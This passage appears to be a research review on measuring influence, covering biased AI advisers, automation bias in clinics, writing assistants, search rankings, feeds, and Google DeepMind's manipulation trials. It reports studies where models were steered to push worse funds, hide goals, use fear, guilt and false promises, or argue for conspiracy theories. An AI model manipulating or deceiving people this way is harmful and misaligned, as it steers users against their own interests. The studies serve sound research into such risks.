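*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested advice in both directions. Online participants decided how much of a regular income to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. One fund charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage of the final value. For any amount invested, one of the two paid more, but it was not obvious which. Participants' earnings depended on their choice.

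A random draw determined which fund the adviser promoted. The AI adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers presented either neutrally or as a service of the participant's bank. In the bank version, participants knew that the bank could profit from their choice. Other participants got advice from a human layperson who earned a commission. Without advice, 63.7 percent of participants chose the better fund.

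| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | M of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 0.53 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 0.55 |
| Human layperson | 80.1% | 48.8% | 0.31 |

If the neutral chatbot promoted each fund half the time, about 61 percent of participants would choose the better one, only three points below the figure without advice. A trial of this size could not distinguish that difference from no effect, so the chatbot would appear neither to harm nor to help its users, even though it changed the choices of a large share of them.

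The researchers told the chatbot which fund to promote, so these results show what a biased adviser can do, and ordinary chatbots may behave differently. When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better fund without promoting either, it was right 99 percent of the time. They ran the treatments on different days instead of randomly assigning participants to them. This weakens the comparisons with no advice and with human advisers, though adjusting for participants' backgrounds changed the estimates little. The M for each adviser doesn't have this problem.

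*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) adds that misleading AI can talk financially capable people out of correct choices. More than 87 percent of people investing larger amounts chose the better fund unaided, but fewer than half did after misleading AI advice. The drop is large, but the 87 percent is weak evidence of skill. Only about 28 percent of people investing smaller amounts chose correctly without advice, so about 72 percent of them picked the fund with the lower percentage fee. Most people seem to have preferred that fund however much they invested, though it was the right one only for larger amounts.

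### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as a sales forecast, researchers often ask for an estimate, give advice and then ask again. They calculate the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who forecasts sales of 100, receives a recommendation of 200 and changes the forecast to 140 has a weight of advice of 40/100, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person didn't change the forecast, and 1 means they adopted the advice completely.

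To relate this to M, write w for the weight and rearrange the formula:

final = (1 − w) × initial + w × advice

For a yes/no choice, the probability of choosing x without advice, 0.30, replaces the initial estimate. Advice for x counts as 1 and advice against it counts as 0. If w is 0.4, the final probability of choosing x is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 = 0.58 after advice for x and 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 after advice against it. These are the same probabilities as before, and M equals w.

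For numerical estimates, an average weight of 0.4 on the advice can mean that everyone moves 40 percent of the way toward it, or that 40 percent of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. The difference matters if people act on their estimates. If shop managers forecast 100, the AI advises 200, and they order more stock only when their forecast exceeds 150, then none of them order more in the first case and 40 percent do in the second.

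The ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. If the manager starts at 100, gets advice of 101 and ends at 104, the weight is 4. The ratio is undefined when the advice and the first estimate are identical, so researchers must exclude those cases.

A more basic problem is that the first estimate stands in for what the person would have decided without advice. People may improve an estimate just by thinking again, and the weight of advice counts this as the adviser's influence. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with a similar before-and-after design at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. Physicians who saw the same patients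 assessed both versions without knowing which was which. But a health worker who expects feedback may write a less careful first draft. A comparison group that revises without feedback would capture the effect of a second look, and a group that never expects feedback would show whether expecting it makes first drafts worse.

### Following correct and incorrect advice

How often people follow AI advice overall does not show whether they can tell good advice from bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested good and bad advice separately in four experiments. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers randomly assigned each student an assistant that argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the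 first four conversations. For the fifth, they randomly selected either a question the student had answered correctly or one the student had answered incorrectly, and the assistant always argued against the student's answer.

In that last conversation, 79 percent of the students adopted the assistant's answer. Their accuracy on the question barely changed, from 51 to 47 percent, because the assistant was wrong about half the time. The students adopted 76 percent of its correct answers and 82 percent of its wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

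Students learned to distrust a bad assistant when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's final answer.

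| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Assistant right in earlier conversations | Assistant wrong in earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

Without the correct answers, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be chance.

These percentages include students who would have changed their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated from the students' stated confidence that about 40 percent would have switched by chance in the first experiment. Subtracting this baseline from the 79 percent who switched suggests an M of about 0.39, although the baseline was calculated, not measured with a comparison group. In the third experiment, the students' average confidence was 95 percent, so the same calculation gives a baseline of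 only 2 or 3 percent. The advice probably caused nearly all of the switching in that experiment.

Students were better at resisting falsehoods when they knew something about the subject. In the opening conversations, which covered questions they had answered confidently, they accepted 84 percent of true answers that contradicted their own but only 57 percent of false ones. This gap disappeared on questions they were unsure about, where people would normally want advice.

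Professional training does not remove *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to check its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

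Physicians with access to only error-free recommendations gave the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent in the group with errors, a raw difference of 14.4 percentage points. The second group's recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the errors affected only those cases, the difference there was about 29 points. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because both groups had access to advice, the trial does not show whether ChatGPT with occasional errors is better or worse than no ChatGPT.

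In some tasks, experienced people are less likely to follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating for 79.7 percent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The two groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so a study without wrong ones would not have shown the difference between them.

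### Advice in working clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, tested whether access to an AI adviser helped real patients in Kenya. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 facilities, where clinical officers with three years of medical training provided the care. The researchers randomized 103 officers to use the record system with or without a language model that commented on their notes. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who switched back and forth might have applied what they had learned from the AI to patients in the comparison group.

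Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between officers and facilities, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit or harm.

This result measures patients' health and gives little evidence of how far the AI influenced the officers. An adviser can change many decisions without visibly affecting patients' health if most patients would have recovered anyway. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and found that officers had followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases and partly in 57.3 percent.

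The main evidence for the improvement claimed in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) is that reviewers gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes that officers recorded with the AI. But the AI commented on those notes, so part of the improvement may be in how officers wrote up their decisions rather than in the decisions themselves. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in several specific decisions, including the correct use of antibiotics and new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

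An earlier review of 1,469 records from clinics in Kenya, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked at harmful advice separately. The model made harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations (58 percent) appeared in the final notes. Overall, clinicians changed their notes after only 38 percent of encounters. The difference is worrying, but the review had no comparison group, and some clinicians might have written the same thing without the AI.

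### Reported compliance and observed decisions

For advice about private life, researchers usually have to ask people what they did. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial at AISI with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed personal topics reported following advice from their conversation, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group.

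The researchers describe this as substantial influence on behaviour. But neither 0.756 nor the difference of 16.1 percentage points is M, because some people would have done what the chatbot suggested anyway, and the two groups received different advice. Someone in one group might report having asked for a pay rise, and someone in the other having bought watercolours. A trial could measure M by randomly giving people one of two equally sensible suggestions and then asking everyone about both actions.

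One result comes closer to testing whether the content of the advice matters. The researchers randomly gave some of the chatbots the participant's background and earlier survey answers. This increased the share of participants who said they followed the advice, from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. However, the two groups may have received different suggestions, and some may have been easier to carry out.

High compliance did not bring lasting benefits. Personal advice slightly lowered well-being immediately after the conversation, compared with talking about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who reported following the advice felt better than those who did not, but the same was true in the hobby group. Those who followed advice may have been more motivated to change from the start.

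Luettgau and colleagues caution that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought was desirable. "Following" advice is also vague, since one person may count a single walk as taking up exercise and another may not. Studies that record a judge's ruling or a choice between two funds avoid these problems.

People can also misjudge how much they rely on an adviser. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated the assistant that had always been wrong as less accurate than the one that had always been right, yet they adopted both assistants' final answers equally often. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) studied the AI tool at the same Kenyan clinic company, and every surveyed clinician who had used the tool said that it improved their care. The later trial could not confirm that it reduced treatment failure, though the clinicians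 may still have been right about other aspects of care.

### Suggestions while writing

A writing assistant can influence people without advising them to do anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant that suggested text as they typed and was set up to favour one side or the other. The suggestions affected the opinions in the posts and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

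*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, extended this work with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (March 2026). Participants' attitudes moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is about 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, though effects on different scales are only roughly comparable.

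Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Attitudes also shifted among people who didn't accept the suggested text, so counting only accepted suggestions would underestimate the assistant's influence.

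*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such an assistant, offers a possible explanation. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas suggested by a biased assistant. The researchers caution that their evidence is not strictly causal.

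## How much can search rankings and feeds steer what people do?

A biased writing assistant influences people through the ideas it puts in front of them. Search engines and social media feeds also choose what people see, usually without arguing for anything. Their means of power, in Dahl's sense, is the order in which they show items. Researchers have measured responses ranging from a click to an opinion about a war.

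### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can steer the people who use its platform. They had competition regulators in mind. Regulators usually begin by defining a market and looking at prices, which is difficult when a service is free and connects viewers, creators and advertisers. The new measure requires only the effect of the firm's actions on what people do:

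P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over every person u in U, and |U| is the number of people.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U | The people who use the platform | Ten shoppers |
| z(u) | What person u does under the current system | Whether the shopper buys a certain kettle when the assistant stays silent |
| F | The set of actions that the firm could take | Recommending the kettle, listing it first, and so on |
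| z_f(u) | What u would do if the firm took action f | Whether the shopper buys the kettle after a recommendation |
| dist | The distance between the two outcomes | 0 if the shopper makes the same choice, 1 if not |
| E | The expected value, because behaviour is partly random | The average over many similar occasions |
| sup | The supremum, which is in practice the largest value that any action in F gives | The result for the most effective action |

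Like Dahl's M, the formula compares what people do with what they would otherwise do. But it measures each change as a distance, which is never negative, so opposite changes add up instead of cancelling out as they do in M. In the earlier example of ten kettle shoppers, M was only 0.1, but the average distance is 0.3 because the recommendation changed what three of them did.

Unlike M, which describes one act, P also describes the most effective act available. If listing the kettle first would change what four of the ten shoppers do, and no other act would change more of their decisions, P is 0.4 even if the shop never lists it first. Dahl defined M for a particular A and B, but P is an average over a whole population, so a firm with a small P can still have great power over a few people.

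Hardt and colleagues use performative power, P, to separate two ways of making money from predictions. A video platform can learn what viewers already like, or it can steer them towards habits that are easier to predict and sell. They prove that the extra accuracy a firm can gain by steering is at most a fixed multiple of P. A firm with almost no performative power is close to Dahl's chameleon, because it can do little better than predict what people will do anyway. The measure can also cover creators who adapt their videos to a ranking. In their model, competition between platforms reduces performative power.

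### Why one trial gives a lower bound

Nobody can test every action a platform might take. But the largest effect of any action is at least as large as the effect of the one a trial tests. The average size of people's changes is also at least as large as their average change, since opposite changes partly cancel out in the second figure. Together, these two steps give

P ≥ average of |change caused by f| ≥ |average change caused by f|

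For the kettle shoppers, the inequality is 0.4 ≥ 0.3 ≥ 0.1. A trial estimates the average treatment effect, which is the last number, so it gives a minimum for P.

This works only if the comparison group gets the platform's current system, because P measures change from that system. If a trial compares two new rankings and finds a gap of 0.2, at least one of them must differ from the current ranking by 0.1 or more, so P is at least 0.1. The participants also have to represent the population, and one person's ranking must not affect what others do. The trial's estimate contains random error, so a cautious researcher would use the lower end of its confidence interval.

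Hardt and colleagues apply this reasoning to an earlier study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who compared advertisements that narrowly won a higher position with ones that narrowly missed it. First place brought 0.0048 more clicks per display than second place, so P is at least 0.0048. This is a tiny change in probability, but it's also a 21 percent increase, because only about 2.3 percent of displays in second place led to a click. Studies of rankings often report relative increases, which can make an effect look much larger than M does.

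### The Powermeter experiment

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the performative power of search engines without the search companies' help. They built Powermeter, a Chrome extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. Each time a participant searched on Google, the extension randomly showed the normal page or one of six altered versions. Three versions swapped two of the top three ordinary results. The others hid shopping boxes, hid shopping boxes and advertisements, or hid both and swapped the top two results. On Bing, the researchers tested only the swap of the top two results.

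The extension took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice, and it never added anything to the page. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, when participants might have behaved differently because they knew about the study. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Almost 99 percent were on Google.

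In the normal order, Google's top result received 43 percent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24 percent. If x is clicking on that result and w is moving it down, M is 0.24 − 0.43 = −0.19. The table shows effects of this kind as a share of the clicks the result would otherwise have received.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result | Searches covered |
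|---|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42–44% | All Google searches |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% | All Google searches |
| Shopping box added | 23% | Searches with a shopping box |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% | Searches with a shopping box |
| Shopping box added, and moved down one place | 53% | Searches with a shopping box |
| Ads and shopping box added, and moved down one place | 66% | Searches with a shopping box |

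The researchers give the first figure as 42 percent in one place and 44 percent in another. The last four rows cover only 3.2 percent of the recorded clicks. The extension could not add boxes or advertisements, so the researchers worked out the effect of adding them by comparing normal pages with pages where it had hidden them.

In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks. But Google's own choice for first place got more clicks than the results that the extension moved there, so clicks depended on the result as well as its position. Moving a result down had a larger effect on clicks for searches with many possible results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results of such searches are about equally relevant, so users have little reason to look past the first. This explanation is plausible, though the comparison between searches was not randomized.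 It would mean that rankings have more influence when users care less about which result they get.

Tens of thousands of clicks allow precise estimates for these 85 people, but the researchers recruited them personally or by email, and they may not resemble other users. The European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a move of two places, which is reassuring. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches. The experiment also tested only small changes, partly because people notice bad results. An earlier Bing experiment, part of the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because the changes made the results worse.

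### From clicks to the Google Shopping case

The Commission's investigation concerned Google's price-comparison service. In 2017, it fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring this service over its rivals, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Google in 2024. Google had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, while showing its own in eye-catching boxes. The combined changes in Powermeter imitate a mild version of these practices.

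A rival that loses clicks on Google doesn't necessarily lose the same share of its visitors, since some arrive by other routes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how to account for this with a thought experiment. Suppose that 80 percent of a rival's visitors who come through links come from Google, and that 70 percent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. Take 66 percent as the loss for a site in first place, and reduce it by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect in second place. Google could then redirect

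0.80 × 0.70 × (0.80 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

or about 30 percent of the rival's traffic. The calculation shows a regulator what data to collect, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. The 66 percent includes the effect of advertisements, whereas the case was about shopping boxes. Using the 53 percent for boxes alone lowers the result to about 24 percent. On the other hand, Google often moved rivals by more than one place, which would raise it. Both percentages are also averages over every kind of site that ranked first, and price-comparison services may differ from the rest.

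Clicks were the only response Powermeter recorded. This is a serious limit in a competition case, but the data are still useful there because lost visitors are part of the alleged harm. Clicks are only a first step toward measuring what people buy or believe, since someone who clicks on a different shop may still buy the same kettle at the same price.

### Removing AI summaries from search

Powermeter could not count searches that ended without a click, which matter more now that Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used another Chrome extension to study the effect of these summaries. In January and February 2026, they randomly assigned 1,065 people in the United States to three groups for two weeks. The comparison group of 396 used Google as usual. For 374 others, the extension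 hid the summaries and moved the remaining results up. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search service.

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown a summary to someone in the group that could not see summaries. The researchers could therefore compare searches that called for a summary in both groups, much as the Wisconsin researchers could compare similar cases because they kept the risk recommendations that the judge never saw. Google produced summaries for about 42 percent of searches. The figures below cover clicks on unpaid links to outside websites.

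| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without a click, where Google produced a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click, where Google produced no summary | 50% | 47% |

Where a summary appeared, it cut clicks by 38 percent. If x is finishing a search without visiting an outside site, M is 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18. The small differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, as expected, since the extension changed nothing on those pages. Across all searches, including those that triggered no summary, summaries reduced clicks from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, or about 19 percent. This smaller figure is the one that measures the effect on publishers' total traffic from these searches, and it will grow if Google shows summaries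 more often.

The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. Summaries lower down made no detectable difference, but Google did not choose their position at random, so the two sets of searches may have differed. The two groups searched about equally often and clicked on about as many advertisements.

Hiding the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with Google, how easy they felt it was to find information, or how much they trusted AI. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take traffic from publishers without a measurable benefit to users. The summaries could still have benefits that the survey missed. More than 95 percent of participants either noticed no change in their search results or were unsure, and a summary that saves half a minute could be useful without affecting how someone rates two weeks of searching. The survey also did not measure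 what people learned from their searches, so it cannot show whether those who read only the summary came away with different beliefs.

People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, about 0.36 times per search, and were less satisfied. But many removed the extension, and some installed other software to get around it. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode least, so this comparison is no longer properly random. The departures suggest that a platform cannot always impose a large change as easily as a small one.

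### Reordering hostile posts

A feed is also a ranked list, but researchers who study feeds have mostly looked for effects on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from their usual feeds to a chronological one, with the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which were published in 2023. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. Related studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

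Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may offset others. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested a narrower change on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These were about a tenth of the posts participants normally saw.

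The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with no changes to the feeds during the first three. In one part, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, which reduced the number they saw by 91 percent. In the other part, it added more hostile posts, which increased exposure by 23 percent. Comparison groups kept their normal feeds. Afterward, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

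People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group did (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder). Both intervals come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties, but this doesn't mean that a week with a different feed reverses three years of growth. The survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Short surveys within the feed also found changes of about five points in anger, but these didn't appear in the final survey.

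The researchers could not choose from all the posts on X, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe the wider problem that an extension changes what one user sees locally but cannot change the platform's own systems. They suggest running experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and modify feeds. In terms of performative power, outside researchers can test only a few of the actions in F. The platform can test far more of them but usually keeps the results private.

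### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's feed algorithm in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people.

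This produced two experiments, one among people who had used the chronological feed and one among people who had used the algorithmic feed. In each, some people switched to the other feed and some kept the one they had. The table shows how those who switched differed from those who stayed, in percentage points.

| Response | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
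| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

None of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from zero. These are intent-to-treat effects, meaning the effects of being assigned to a feed whether or not the person kept using it. About 85 percent of participants said they kept using their assigned feed, and estimates for those people alone were similar.

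On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off also moved people in a conservative direction, by 0.02. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a full reversal, which would have been a shift of about 0.12 the other way.

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people chose to follow. It showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. So when a long-time user switches the algorithm off, their chronological feed still shows posts from accounts that the algorithm introduced.

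Dahl's formula has one term for what happens if A does not act, which here could mean either that the algorithm stops today or that it never ran. The Meta experiment tested the first case. Removing the algorithm for a few months had no detectable effect on attitudes, but the years of exposure before that could still have had a lasting effect. The X experiment comes closer to the second case because it included people who had chosen to avoid the algorithm, though some of them may have used it in the past.

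However, those people were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than was typical. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for these characteristics, but they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. The data on which accounts people followed make the researchers' explanation credible but don't rule out this one. The results may also be specific to X in 2023, and the effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

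### Why clicks move more than attitudes

Part of the gap between effects on clicks and effects on attitudes comes from how researchers report them. Powermeter's loss of 42 percent is a relative change, while the rise of 5.5 percentage points in a political opinion is an absolute one. The share who called the Trump investigations unacceptable rose from 19.6 to 25.2 percent, a relative increase of 28 percent. Measured as M, the effects on clicks are about three times as large as those on attitudes: about 0.19 for Powermeter and 0.18 for the AI summaries, compared with 0.055 and 0.074 for the two opinions on X.

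A ranking also affects attitudes less directly than it affects clicks, because it has to change what people read, and that reading has to change their opinions. Suppose that reading an article shifts people's opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale. If moving the article from first to second place stops 19 in 100 people from reading it, average opinion changes by only 0.19 × 5, or about 1 point. If those 19 people instead read another article that makes the same case, average opinion may not change at all.

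Such small shifts are hard to detect. With one search per person, a trial would need about 95 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting Powermeter's drop from 43 to 24 percent. For the same chance of detecting a 1-point shift in opinions with a standard deviation of 25 points, it would need almost 10,000 in each group. A trial can therefore report "no detectable effect" on attitudes even when there is an effect of the size one would expect from a large change in clicks.

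Some attitudes also change more easily than others. Someone choosing between two similar search results has little at stake, whereas party loyalty usually rests on years of experience. In the X experiment, views on current events shifted, but party identification and hostility towards the other party did not. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

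Behaviour does not always move more than attitudes. In the experiment with hostile posts, people's feelings towards the other party changed, but their likes, reposts and time spent on X did not detectably change. This is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same, because the experiment was small. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 percent in their comparison group, and there were too few participants to establish whether that difference was real.

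## Which of these effects count as power, and whose power is it?

All the trials so far measure differences of the kind Dahl called power, but the influence took different forms. Some participants were given sound arguments, some were given false claims, and some only saw search results in a new order. Suppose that two chatbots each raise the share of smokers who join a programme to quit from 20 to 30 percent. M is 0.10 for both, even if one explains the risk of lung disease accurately and the other invents a law that fines smokers. Someone also had to set up each chatbot, and M is the same whether the power belongs to the chatbot or to that person.

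### Good reasons and deception

Dahl would count both effects as power. He used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably because he wanted to capture the basic idea they share. The philosopher Seth Lazar takes a similarly broad view in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). In one of his examples, Alice wants Bob to reveal his company's secrets. She could threaten to have his arm broken, hack into his computer, or show him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society. Lazar counts all three as exercises of power over Bob, the last because it changes what Bob believes and wants.

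On a narrower view, only influence that bypasses or undermines a person's judgment is objectionable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion has open aims, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to reject them. Manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study treats manipulation as a harm in itself, called process harm, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person.

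One can accept both Dahl's measure and this definition, since M measures how much A changes B's behaviour and the definition classifies the means A uses. The disagreement is about whether influence through good reasons needs any justification. Lazar thinks it does. He argues that power over others raises objections based on freedom, equality and collective self-determination even when it serves good ends, so it must also follow proper procedures and be held by people with the authority to use it. On this view, a company whose honest chatbot shapes what millions of people believe about a tax may lack the authority to do so, though someone who objects only to manipulation would see no problem.

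Effect sizes can't settle that dispute, but trials can test whether manipulation is the more powerful means of influence and whether counting an AI's manipulative tactics shows how much influence it has.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation trials

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a question, such as which of two invented health supplements they preferred, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read static information cards.

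Both versions of the AI had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Under "explicit steering", the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures the AI's effect beyond that of a one-sided text. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts for all three countries combined. The rows on changed views cover only people who initially leaned against the side that the AI or the cards promoted.

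| Response | Static cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
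| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

If x is changing the preferred fund, the explicitly steered AI had an M of about 0.30 compared with the cards. Its effects on actions were smaller, and the effects on donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance. The finance bonus also went into whatever allocation the participant had chosen, so the higher figure suggests more confidence in that allocation, whether or not the AI had recommended it.

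The researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and blaming an out-group. These tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of the AI's replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Yet the share of people who changed sides was only about three percentage points higher under explicit steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

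In finance, the instruction to manipulate made no clear difference to people who initially disagreed with the AI, but it strengthened the views of those who already agreed. In health, it raised by 14 percentage points the share of people who changed their preferred supplement. The researchers did not count tactics in either domain, so they cannot say whether the tactics caused the difference.

Individual tactics gave mixed results as well. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the AI maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear mainly when a participant was already resisting. The counts are also imprecise, because the model that detected tactics was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent on a set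 of difficult ones. Such errors can hide a real relationship.

Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring propensity, meaning how often a model tries to manipulate, separately from efficacy, meaning how far it changes beliefs and behaviour. Their results support this, but they don't show that honest persuasion works as well as manipulation. The researchers define rational persuasion as requiring open aims, and even the AI with the milder instructions concealed its goal.

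### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues varied the truth of the AI's case more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments.

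| Version of the AI | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
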